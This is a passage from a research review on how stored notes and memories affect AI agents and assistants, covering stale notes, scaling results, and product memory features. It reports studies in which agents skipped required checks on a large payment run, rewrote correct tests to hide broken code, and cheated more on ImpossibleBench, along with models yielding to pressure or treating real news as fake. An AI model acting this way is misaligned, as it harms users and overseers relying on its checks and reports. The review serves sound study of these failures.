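|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
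| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, died more than twice as often with the old notes as without any, and its success rate fell from 28.8% to 14.4%. Indecision partly explains the low death rate without notes, since about 43% of those runs ended with the agent neither dead nor at the goal.

GPT-4o made three runs from the same starting position with different sets of notes. With all its notes, it walked onto a square that had become a hole and died at step 9. With the stale note removed, it went around the hole and reached the goal at step 26. Without notes, it avoided the holes but ran out of time at step 50.

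GPT-4o could identify most of the stale notes when asked, but it didn't use this ability while choosing moves. Its F1 score for identifying them in this setting, which combines the share of stale notes it found with the share of its warnings that were right, was above 0.91 out of 1. Checking all 64 notes at once before the start reduced its death rate only to 66.0%, so checking them in batches made a large difference.

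Replacing the model's judgments with perfect labels did not significantly increase success any further. Checked notes weren't much better than no notes, because the grid already contained everything the agent needed, so the comparison is a good measure of the harm from old notes but a poor test of how much good ones can help. GLM-5.1 was also an exception when squares changed during the game, dying slightly less often with all its notes (3.2%) than without them (4.8%).

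Checking works only if the model reads the current evidence correctly. When the grid was a picture, GLM-5.1's F1 score fell to 0.067. In one case the model reported with full confidence that a square was light blue ice, which matched its note, but the picture showed a dark hole.

### Notes that discourage checking

A note can also make an agent less likely to check. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote its own note for later sessions. Of 599 such notes, 93% were rated broader than the user's instruction.

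The next session was a simulated task with much more at stake, such as a $1.2 million payment run that included an unverified account. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The agent could have run some of these checks without bothering the user.

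The user really had waived confirmation, so these notes weren't stale, but they left out the waiver's scope, one of the eight fields in the record that Ding and colleagues recommend. Giving the agent the original conversation instead of its note usually did less harm, with unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of runs. But when the agent processed a batch of decisions, the conversation could be as harmful as the note.

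### Bad runs that become new notes

Deleting a wrong note may not be enough if the agent keeps records of what it did while following the note. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent can later read those records and derive the same wrong rule again. Their evidence for this so far is a correlation between earlier and later rules.

They also compared storing records of past runs with storing rules inferred from them. Across three benchmarks and three models, records led to higher success than rules in seven of nine cases. The best method overall stored only records, used them to work out advice for each new task and then discarded the advice. Memory usually helped, but in a simulated science lab Llama 4 Scout solved 7.2% of tasks with both records and rules, compared with 9.4% without memory. As in Kwon's shopping problems, keeping the original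 records seems safer than keeping only the rules drawn from them.

Errors can also spread from one stored run to the next. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that a driving agent's performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs after the researchers added errors to its initial memory. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that, in multi-turn conversations, repairing the corrupted memory limited an error's spread better than correcting the questions it had affected.

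### Checking the screen before each stored step

*PreAct* (Li, 2026) moves the decision about when to trust a memory out of the language model. After an agent first completes a task, PreAct turns the run into a small program. A program for adding a contact, for example, checks that the "First name" field is on the screen before typing the name. If an expected item is missing, the program stops and the full agent takes over. A successful repeat doesn't use a language model for each step, and on WebArena it ran 8.5 to 13 times faster.

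Removing the checks before each step had only a small effect. In matched runs on 15 phone tasks, the version with checks solved 0.67 more tasks on average, which wasn't statistically significant. Li attributes this to the screen rarely changing unexpectedly in such short tasks.

Checking each program before storing it mattered more. PreAct runs each new program from a clean start and uses the benchmark's scoring to check whether it did the job. One program filled in the contact form and pressed "Save" without creating a contact. When Li switched this check off, agents solved fewer tasks on their second pass than on their first because they reused faulty programs. The check increased the number of tasks solved by 2.6 out of 15 on phones, 2.6 out of 6 on desktops and 1.75 out of 12 on WebArena.

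On WebArena, the check rejected about 83% of programs, and agents solved four fewer tasks on the second pass because they had nothing to reuse. Letting the full agent start from scratch in those cases cut the loss to one task.

Both checks have limits outside a benchmark. Rerunning a program to test it would repeat any email or payment it had sent, and a real assistant seldom has an independent scorer. The check before each step confirms only that the expected items are on the screen, so advice to click the orange "Refund" button without choosing a destination would pass.

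## How the behaviour changes with model size and capability

In *The Compliance Trap*, agents that solved more tasks on their own lost more points to wrong notes, mostly because they had more successes to lose. Other studies differ on whether larger or more capable models follow supplied text more or less, and some find that it depends on the text. The results differ partly because the studies define "larger" or "more capable" differently.

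### Three ways to rank models

Some studies compare models from one family by parameter count, such as Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. This works only when developers publish the counts, which rules out Claude, GPT and Gemini. Other studies rank models by how many tasks they solve without notes, so the ranking depends on the tasks. A general index, such as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, gives each model one public score based on many benchmarks. Rankings by size and by capability can differ, since a recent small model may solve more tasks than an older one several times its size.

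None of these comparisons isolates the effect of size. That would require two models that differ only in their number of parameters, with the same training text in the same order and the same later tuning. Pythia, a family of open models, comes close because its developers trained every size on the same text in the same order. In Cerebras-GPT, another open family, the larger models were trained on more text. Two Claude models can differ in size, data, tuning and release date at once, so any of these could explain a difference in their behaviour.

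### False claims and competing passages

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared models within the Pythia and Cerebras-GPT families, from 14 million to 13 billion parameters. They measured how much a model favours words that have appeared in its context, whether or not those words are relevant. Larger models were better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant words. The Llama 3 tests also found that larger models were better at ignoring false claims about capitals. In that study, however, larger models more often followed notices about removed Python functions.

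An older benchmark found that larger models were easier to mislead. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ConflictBank*, took facts from Wikidata and changed one detail in each. They made three kinds of conflict:

- a plain falsehood;
- a false claim with a future date, such as Elon Musk being the chief executive of Google in 2035;
- a claim about a different person with the same name, such as another Elon Musk who studied at a different university.

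Llama 3 70B then wrote passages supporting the claims in the style of an encyclopedia, book or news report. Twelve models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 series, answered multiple-choice questions about facts they already knew.

When the prompt contained only the conflicting passage, every model had a memorization ratio below 50%. When it also contained a passage supporting the trained answer, every ratio rose above 50%, but larger models in a series had lower ratios. In Llama 2, the ratio was 5.1 points lower at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion, and another 6.4 points lower at 70 billion. Larger models also favoured whichever passage came last. When that was the conflicting passage, the ratio was 56.4% for Llama 2 7B and 39.0% for Llama 2 70B.

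Following the changed passage is sometimes correct in this test, because a claim about 2035 can be true alongside a different claim about today, and two people can share a name. When Su and colleagues added the year or a description of the person to the question, Llama 3 70B's ratio fell from 67.5% to 8.3%. With that detail added, the passage's answer was the right one, so a low ratio meant the model had read the question correctly. The averages that show the effect of size combine all three kinds of conflict, so they don't distinguish models that were misled from models that read carefully.

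The choice of questions may also have affected the comparison. If the researchers selected questions separately for each model, as their description suggests, the larger models' sets would include more obscure facts. Models are more easily misled about such facts, so a larger model could look easier to mislead than a smaller one even if the two were equally hard to mislead about the facts they both knew.

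### Resisting a user who insists

Larger instruction-tuned models seem less likely to abandon an answer when a user openly insists on a wrong one (De Marez and colleagues, 2026, cited by Hu and Ramachandran). Hu and Ramachandran contrast this with their own result that larger Qwen3 models relied more on a stale note with a newer date.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) found a similar pattern with medical questions. It tested 20 model configurations, including open models from 2 to 253 billion parameters, on ten patient records. The user's pressure rose through five levels, ending with a demand that the model withdraw its disagreement. Smaller models generally failed more often as the pressure rose, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also gave in occasionally.

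In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), when everyone else in a discussion disagreed with a model's moral judgment, less capable models changed their position 91.5% of the time and more capable ones 41.5%. The more capable models became most confident in their original view when only some of the others disagreed. Holding firm isn't necessarily better, though, because a moral question may have no agreed answer.

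*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such advantage for stronger models. OpenAI's o3 gave in to false pressure in 18.0% of cases, compared with 13.0% for the older GPT-4.1. The paper attributes this to GPT-4.1's strong tendency to accept claims as true before any pressure, which left it little room to agree more. However, the correlation between that tendency and giving in was weak across six models (−0.16, p = 0.77), so the evidence for this explanation comes mostly from GPT-4.1.

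Resisting pressure and following a note are different skills, and *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) scores them separately. It counts a model as sycophantic if it changes its answer only because a user insists on another, and as stubborn if it keeps its answer when the prompt contains a passage that supports another. By this standard, a model that ignores an insistent user but follows a note with a later date could be right both times, because the date is some evidence about the present, while insistence is very little. Following the note is a mistake in the Qwen3 test because the date is misleading.

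### Notes that help weaker coding agents

Accurate notes can also affect weak and strong agents differently. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents notes about bugs that an earlier agent had fixed in the same project. Each note was about 270 tokens long and described the bug's location, its cause, the fix and how the agent tested it. For each new bug, the software chose one note and told the agent to read it first. In the full REM system, an agent whose fix failed a test also got a record of the earlier edits for one turn.

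The table shows how many of 99 bugs each Claude model fixed. For the last column, the researchers gave the model a summary of the run that the benchmark labels as related to the bug. These summaries were available for 97 of the 99 bugs.

| Model | No notes | Retrieved summary | Full REM | Summary of labelled run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 27 | 26 |
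| Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 40 | 42 |
| Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 47 | 50 |

Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 47.5% to 39.4% when it was given the retrieved summary. Chen and colleagues conclude that notes help agents of middling ability and hurt the strongest agents by displacing their own reasoning. The loss with the labelled run's summary suggests that poor retrieval isn't the whole cause. But Sonnet 5 fixed the most bugs without notes and fixed only two fewer with the summary alone, so the harm doesn't grow steadily with ability.

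These figures come from one run per condition, so chance can affect them. The researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 three times, and it fixed 23, 26 and 25 bugs without notes. The table shows the lowest of these results. Sonnet 4.5 gained 4 points from the summary in the first run but only 2 points on average. Chance could also have made Opus 4.8's loss look larger. Every comparison for a model uses the same no-notes run, so one lucky run would make all the notes look harmful.

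A net loss of eight bugs could mean that Opus 4.8 lost ten fixes and gained two, or that it lost fourteen and gained six. The usual test for paired results gives p ≈ 0.04 in the first case and p ≈ 0.12 in the second. The published totals don't show which happened, so the result is suggestive but needs repeating.

The researchers didn't deliberately include wrong or outdated notes, and they didn't measure how stored fixes age as the software changes. The study therefore doesn't show how a stronger agent handles an outdated note.

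### Safer on one task, worse on another

Liang and colleagues tested five Claude models on several kinds of task, and their ranking depended on the task. In the permission experiments, where the notes included permission to skip confirmation, the newer models skipped necessary checks much less often than the older ones.

In another experiment, each agent spent ten coding sessions on code that was correct but had outdated tests. Updating the test was the right repair, and many agents recorded that lesson in a note. The agents then faced 50 cases where the test was correct and the code was broken, so updating the test would hide the fault. In one case, the code gave an unknown user administrator rights.

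A final experiment used ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the specification, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. In the table, the figures for unsafe actions are averages over everyday and coding scenarios, and the last column is the change in cheating caused by notes.

| Model | Unsafe actions, no notes | Unsafe actions, with notes | Faults hidden, with notes | Change in cheating, points |
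|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 80% | 78% | +4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 54% | 77% | +19 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8% | 39% | 82% | +16 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 41% | +45 |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 5% | 5% | +1 |

Opus 4.8 was among the safest models with permission notes, but its cheating increased the most, from 29% to 74%. A general tendency of stronger models to trust notes more, or to trust them less, can't explain both results.

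The cheating trend also depends on how the researchers counted unfinished runs. They stopped each run after 300 messages and scored the stopped runs as not cheating, but notes changed how often runs reached that limit. Among finished runs only, notes did affect Fable 5, whose cheating rate rose from 22% without notes to 34% with them. The rate also rose from 60% to 95% for Opus 4.8 and from 30% to 49% for Sonnet 5. Opus 4.7 had little room to increase and rose from 88% to 95%, while Sonnet 4.6 stayed at 60%.

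Each model also wrote its own notes, and the coding experiment used only six sequences of sessions per model. Opus 4.8 hid 8% of faults after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, so the wording of a few notes probably had a large effect. Fable 5's safety filter ended 39% of its sessions with notes, and the researchers counted these as not hiding the fault, which lowered its rate. Excluding those sessions, its rate was 8.7%, still by far the lowest of the five models.

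### Better judgments, less clear answers

A capable model that judges a conflict correctly may still not say so in its answer. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models whether anyone had already studied a research question. The models described the related work in their own words in ordinary answers, and had to answer yes or no in a separate session.

For example, one question was whether a model could use a few of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially" and cited a study that differed in several important ways. When GPT-6 Sol had to choose, it answered no and gave a 30% probability that someone had studied the question.

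Zyskind defines the reporting gap as

$$\Delta = 100\,[P(\text{judged unstudied}) - P(\text{answer plainly says open})]$$

A model that judges 95% of open questions to be unstudied but says so plainly in 30% of its answers has a gap of 65 points between its judgements and its answers. GPT-6 Astra had a gap of this size in a test that gave every model the same list of related work and 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers. Among the other frontier models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had gaps of 22 points, and the rest had gaps of 42 to 45.

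In the wider comparison, 22 models, ranked by the Artificial Analysis index, received the same papers for 120 questions. Capability had a correlation of 0.65 with accurate judgments and 0.81 with the reporting gap. Part of the second correlation follows from how the gap is defined, because some older models wrongly judged open questions to be studied, which made their gaps small or even negative. But the stronger models also hedged more. On the conference questions, plain statements that a question was open became less common as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.75.

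Stronger models remember more published papers, which could make them mention more related work. Accounting for how many of the source papers each model could recall barely changed the correlation with the gap (0.78). Among the 16 current models, the correlation was 0.59, which is much less certain (95% interval 0.07 to 0.89), and several of these models come from the same developers, so they aren't independent. Two other models labelled the answers, and they disagreed on more than a fifth of the answers in some question sets.

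Supplied text can affect a model's answer without changing the judgment behind it. Zyskind's experiment shows this with papers that weren't stale. When the most closely related paper was replaced with one that shared only the topic, hedged answers from the six frontier models fell from 61% to 33%, yet the models judged at least 91% of the questions to be open with either paper. GPT-4o did something similar on the frozen lake, where it could identify most stale notes when asked but still followed them while moving. To find out whether a model trusts a note, a developer therefore has to check its actions as well as its answers about the note.

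### The findings side by side

The table sets these results beside earlier ones from this literature.

| Study | What varied | What conflicted | Direction with size or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Parameters, 0.5B to 72B | One passage for the trained answer, one against it | Larger models followed the conflicting passage more, especially when it came last |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Parameters, 14M to 13B | Context and the model's own expectation | Larger models ignored false claims better and irrelevant words worse |
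| Bae and colleagues | Parameters, 1B to 8B | Prompt and trained knowledge | Larger models resisted false facts more and notices about code less |
| Hu and Ramachandran | Parameters, 0.6B to 8B | Stale note and current entry | Larger models ignored a plain note better but mostly relied more on a newer date |
| Fang and colleagues | Parameters, 7B to 72B | Publication date and relevance | Dates affected larger models less |
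| De Marez and colleagues, as cited by Hu and Ramachandran | Size of instruction-tuned models | User's pressure and the model's answer | Larger models resisted better |
| Chen and colleagues, *REM* | Bugs fixed without notes | Past fix and the agent's own approach | Notes helped or made no difference to three weaker agents and hurt two stronger ones |
| Liang and colleagues | Five Claude models | Past permission or repair and a new situation | Newer models mostly took fewer unsafe actions, but cheating rose more in stronger Sonnet and Opus models |
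| Zyskind | Public capability index | Related papers and the model's own judgment | More capable models judged better but said so less plainly |

### Why the studies disagree

#### Firmer knowledge

Larger models have learned more facts and are more confident about common ones. That would explain why they reject notes that give the wrong capital, and it fits the finding by Kim and colleagues that models favour their trained knowledge where they are confident. It doesn't explain how models treat a note about this afternoon's room, because no model has a trained answer for that. It also doesn't fit the ConflictBank results, unless the larger models' questions really were more obscure.

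#### Better use of clues

A larger model may be better at noticing dates, sources and logical constraints, which would make it more sensitive to both good and misleading clues. In the Qwen3 tests, accurate sources and dates helped the 8B model more than the 0.6B model, and a misleading date also hurt the 8B model more. The same skill would explain why Grok recovered some logic answers from a damaged clue that Llama 8B couldn't use.

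The same explanation could also account for why publication dates swayed larger models less in the search tests. But an explanation that fits both stronger and weaker effects of dates is hard to disprove. Researchers could test it better by telling models how often the dates are accurate, varying that rate, and checking whether larger models adjust their reliance on dates more closely to it.

#### More successes to lose

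The change of sign in the REM results could arise even if notes affected every agent in the same way. Suppose a note rescues a share $r$ of the tasks an agent would have failed and spoils a share $s$ of those it would have solved. If the agent solves a share $b$ without notes, its success rate changes by

$$\Delta = r(1 - b) - s\,b$$

A stronger agent has fewer failures that retrieved notes can fix and more successes that they can undo. If $b$ is the agent's success rate without notes, $r$ is the fraction of failures that notes fix, and $s$ is the fraction of successes that they undo, then notes lower the overall success rate when $b$ exceeds $r/(r + s)$.

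The three pairs of runs with Sonnet 4.5 give rough values for $r$ and $s$. Without notes, the agent failed 223 of 297 attempts. The full REM system turned 20 of those failures into successes, so $r$ is about 9%. It also turned 12 of the 74 successes into failures, so $s$ is about 16%. At these rates, notes do net harm when an agent solves more than 36% of tasks without them. The formula predicts changes of +3.9 points for Haiku 4.5 (observed +1.0), +1.1 for Opus 4.6 (observed 0), −3.0 for Opus 4.8 (observed −7.1) and −4.3 for Sonnet 5 (observed −5.1).

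The match is only suggestive, because some tasks would change outcome between any two runs, even without notes. Those random changes inflate both rates but should cancel out on average, so they can't produce a real loss. Still, the calculation shows that a stronger agent can do worse with notes than without them, even if it is no easier to mislead than a weaker one.

#### Different training

Training has the clearest demonstrated effect, because researchers have varied it while holding size fixed. Instruction tuning made Pythia-6.9B much less likely to keep its learned answer, a far bigger change than any that ConflictBank linked to size. After Su and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-4B further on text containing conflicting facts, it followed a conflicting passage placed last in 82.1% of cases, up from 77.5%.

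Training could also explain why newer Claude models took fewer unsafe actions. Perhaps Anthropic trained them to confirm risky steps, but the published results can't confirm this. Models from different developers also write notes differently. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models. GPT-5.6 was still vulnerable in the coding experiment, where notes raised the share of hidden faults from 36% to 96%.

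### What applies to the frontier models of 2026

Zyskind's result has the most direct support, because the comparison includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. But it concerns research papers, and nobody has shown the same gap for an assistant's notes. Liang and colleagues' tests show that notes can still cause serious errors in models as recent as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. Fable 5 had low rates of unsafe actions and hidden faults, however, so such errors aren't inevitable in a strong model. REM's claim that notes hurt strong agents is based on Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, with one run per condition.

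The evidence on size alone comes from older or much smaller models. ConflictBank's largest models date from 2023 and 2024, and the Qwen3 tests stop at 8 billion parameters. None of the frontier-model studies covered in this report paired a stale note bearing a misleadingly recent date with a live calendar, so it isn't known whether a frontier model would follow the note, as Qwen3 8B did, or rely on the calendar as the better source.

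Chen and colleagues suggest running each new model briefly without notes before deciding whether to give it any. That is sensible, but the runs need to cover the tasks the assistant will do, since Opus 4.8 looked safe on permissions but not on coding tests. A short trial would also detect only large effects. Even with 297 pairs of runs, Sonnet 4.5's 2.7-point gain from REM wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22).

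## Reports from deployed assistants: outdated memories and disbelieved news

Users of commercial assistants usually see only the reply, whereas a researcher running an experiment chooses the note and knows the right answer. Users are also most likely to report a reply when something goes wrong. Some reports describe an assistant that keeps applying an outdated fact about the user. Others describe the opposite failure, in which a model rejects current information that doesn't match its training.

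### Old facts about the user

*Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in Hindustan Times, describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who had told AI chatbots that he had a spouse and three children. After he and his wife separated, he had to tell a chatbot about the separation so that it wouldn't include her in plans for a future trip. The chatbot then kept bringing up the divorce. It suggested that the divorce was stretching him thin when he asked about his schedule, and it linked the divorce to his stress when he complained about work.

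This is weaker evidence of a stale note than it first seems. The chatbot had no information about the separation until he mentioned it, so it didn't miss an update when it included his wife in the plans. His later complaints are about a new, accurate fact that was irrelevant to his questions. *MemSyco-Bench* tests a similar problem, in which an accurate note influences an answer it shouldn't.

The other real cases in the article also involve accurate information. Del Rosario had said he wanted to lose weight, and the chatbot brought this up when he asked for restaurants on a trip where he didn't plan to diet. Mike Taylor, a technology consultant in New Jersey, had mentioned being a British expat, so a chatbot recommended a bar with a "proper pint" when he wanted American dive bars.

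In the article's clearest example of a stale note, a hypothetical user tells a chatbot that they are training for a marathon, then tears a knee ligament and never mentions the injury. Six months later, the chatbot still plans meals for a very active person. The article also imagines a parent who asks about a child's ADHD symptoms and later gets productivity advice meant for someone with attention difficulties. That note was wrong from the start because it attributed the symptoms to the wrong person.

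In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, technology journalist Andrew Grush (2026) describes a real case of a false note. He says he once simulated some stock investments with a chatbot and made it clear that this was just for fun. Almost six months later, when he was planning real investments, the chatbot told him how much one of his invented holdings had gained. The chatbot needed information that the investment was pretend, which the note's age wouldn't have provided. The "type" field in Ding and colleagues' eight-part record could hold this kind of information.

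TechRadar's *I checked Gemini's new Memory summary* reports a similar mix-up, in which Gemini confused the reviewer's real interests with experiments the reviewer had run on it.

Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes a June 2026 FAQ in which OpenAI says that its earlier saved memories "often became stale" and could contradict each other. OpenAI's example is a user with one memory about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle. The FAQ is better evidence that the problem was widespread than any single story, because OpenAI can study its product across many users. But OpenAI was introducing a replacement, which gave it a reason to emphasise the old system's faults.

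#### What a user's report leaves out

These stories show that such failures happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen. If 100 million people each had one conversation a day, and one conversation in a million went badly wrong, there would be 100 failures a day, more than enough for a newspaper article. A failure rate a thousand times higher could produce the same article. Successes also get less attention, although Del Rosario says he values it when the chatbot remembers that his children need car seats.

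The cause is just as hard to establish. In Grush's case, the software may have left out the words "just for fun" when it saved the note. Or it may have saved them but retrieved only part of the note, or the model may have received the full note and ignored those words. Each problem would need a different fix, and only someone with the product's logs could tell which one occurred.

Some users avoid the problem by limiting the chatbot's memory. Taylor turned memory off, and Del Rosario now uses different chatbots for different parts of his life. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also keeps memory off. He told the newspaper that memory definitely affects results, but that "we don't really know how much".

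### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The best-known report of the opposite failure comes from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI. He tested Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, explains that the model's training data ended in 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and described supposed giveaways in the images.

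Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool, so Gemini 3 could not search during this argument. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* also reports that the model had no internet connection at first. Once Karpathy turned search on, Gemini 3 confirmed the headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologised.

Gemini 3 rejected evidence from a user but accepted much the same evidence from its own search. Models behaved similarly in the calculator tests by Yang and colleagues, accepting a false number far more often from a tool than from a user. But with search on, Gemini 3 could also look for more evidence, so we can't tell from this one conversation whether the source made the difference.

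Some distrust of a user's evidence is sensible, since anyone can fake a screenshot and models score better on sycophancy tests when they hold firm against a user's false claims. But a model should need very little evidence to accept that the year is later than its training data. Developers release models after the training data ends, and people use them for months or years afterward, so a model should expect a later date before it reads anything.

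A calculation with invented figures shows how much this expectation matters. Suppose the user's evidence is 19 times as likely to appear if the year is 2025 as if it is 2024. A model that starts by giving 2025 a probability of 90% ends above 99%. If it starts at 1%, the same evidence raises it only to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 19}{0.01 \times 19 + 0.99} \approx 16\%$$

and it will go on looking for signs of forgery. On this reading, the model could assess the evidence quite reasonably and still reach an absurd conclusion, because it started with the wrong idea of when people would be using it.

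Other users have reported similar confusion about the date. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a post on Google's developer forum, the model's reasoning about a script attributed dates in 2025 to a probable fault in the user's system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised but described April 2025 as "about a year from now". In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a forum post by someone who writes an AI newsletter, a summary of Gemini 3's reasoning shows the model treating a nonfiction draft about 2025 as fiction. The title suggests another explanation, that the model was responding as if it were being tested. Neither post establishes whether search was on.

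The forum cases also show that a model's wrong belief about the date can go unnoticed. Both users noticed it only because they read the model's reasoning. A model that edits a news article as if it were fiction might still return a usable draft, and someone who saw only the draft might not notice the mistake.

Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) mentions replies to Karpathy from people who had argued with models about who certain political leaders were. These replies add little evidence without the models' names or settings.

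### A larger check on news answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, avoided some of these problems by asking several assistants the same questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked 30 core questions in late May and early June 2025 and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers.

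They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. Poor sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%. Significant errors of accuracy appeared in 20% of answers, and the rate was similar across assistants, ranging from 18% to 22%. Gemini had the most problems overall because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems.

The accuracy section lists outdated information among the most common issues but doesn't count it separately, so the 20% also includes invented facts, misquotations and other errors. The examples leave no doubt that some answers were out of date:

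- Pope Francis died in April 2025, but in late May ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope. Copilot's answer also gave the date of his death.
- ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left office.
- When asked who had won Portugal's legislative election, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again in May 2025.

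These errors had more than one cause. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot claimed that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. Like an old note, the article was out of date, and better retrieval could have fixed the answer. In an answer for Radio France, Gemini wrote about Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility. Better retrieval could not have fixed that answer, because the White House page it cited already had the correct information.

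Assistants often struggled with questions about fast-moving events. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant faults, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. But changing facts can't be the only source of difficulty, because 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" also had significant faults, and that question depends more on judgement than on recent news.

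The BBC had run a similar test about six months earlier. Among the answers rated by the BBC, the share with any significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. The share with significant accuracy errors fell from 31% to 25%. With samples this size, a difference that large would arise by chance about 11% of the time even if accuracy hadn't changed, so it isn't clear that the assistants had become more accurate.

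These results describe the products of mid-2025. When the results came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Later rounds would be more useful for studying stale information if journalists marked outdated answers separately and recorded whether the cited page was current.

#### FreshQA and questions with moving answers

The 2023 paper *FreshLLMs*, by Tu Vu and colleagues, introduced FreshQA, an early attempt to test how language models handle changing facts. It has 600 questions in four groups. The answers in the first group never change. Those in the second, where "Who is the Pope?" would fit, change over several years, and those in the third usually change within a year. The questions in the fourth group have a false premise.

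Sorting the questions this way helps separate outdated knowledge from general ignorance, because a model that does well on permanent facts but badly on changing ones probably has old information. The researchers also gave each answer a lenient grade, based only on the main answer, and a strict one, which requires every claim in the reply to be correct and current. Copilot's reply about the pope would fail both because its main answer was wrong.

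The answer key for a test like this also goes out of date, so it needs constant updating, and Vu and colleagues promised to keep updating theirs. A score from 2023 therefore can't be compared directly with one from 2026, even for the same 600 questions. FreshQA also covers public facts, which a search can check, whereas no public source lists personal facts such as whether Del Rosario is still married or what he wants to eat on holiday.

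### How the products update and delete memories

#### ChatGPT

ChatGPT's newer memory system rewrites its notes in the background as time passes. According to Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory*, the score for recalling facts in OpenAI's tests rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and the score for following preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. About a quarter of answers still failed OpenAI's test of whether the system stays current.

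None of the three goals directly covers Del Rosario's main complaint, that the chatbot brought up a true fact where it didn't belong. The preferences category includes requests such as not to mention a person again, but the user has to make them. OpenAI also offers a "Don't mention this again" option, which reduces later references without deleting the original source.

#### Claude

According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), Anthropic changed Claude's memory on 25 August 2026. The older version summarised past chats every 24 hours. The new one saves individual topics during a chat, so if a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation can already use the new date.

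This makes explicit updates faster, but another default setting could leave a note out of date. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health unless the user turns that option on. With the option off, Claude could save that someone is training for a marathon but not that they have torn a ligament. There is a good privacy reason for the setting, but here it would exclude the fact that makes the old note wrong.

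Claude now shares its memory between chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who explains once how their team defines its metrics, after which Cowork uses those definitions in every quarterly review. If the team later changes a definition without telling Claude, the old one could end up in every new review until someone corrects the note.

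#### Gemini

Paying Gemini users in the United States can read and edit a summary of what the assistant remembers about them. Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reports that Gemini also keeps a dated history of changes. The dates help a user trace a mistake, but they show only when the memory changed. The model also may not receive the dates on this settings page when it answers.

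Gemini can also use information from connected services such as Gmail and Calendar. Google warns on a help page that when a user updates or deletes data in a connected app, Gemini's responses may not reflect the change for days. It gives an email and a photo as examples. If the same delay applied to Calendar details, Gemini might still place a meeting in Room A after the organiser had moved it to Room B.

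#### What deletion leaves behind

In all three products, deleting a chat can leave a fact from it in use:

| Product | What may remain after the user deletes a chat | What else to remove |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A separate saved memory created from the chat | The saved memory and any other source containing the fact |
| Claude, new version | Memory entries created from the chat | The individual entries |
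| Gemini | The same fact in a connected app | The app's connection to Gemini |

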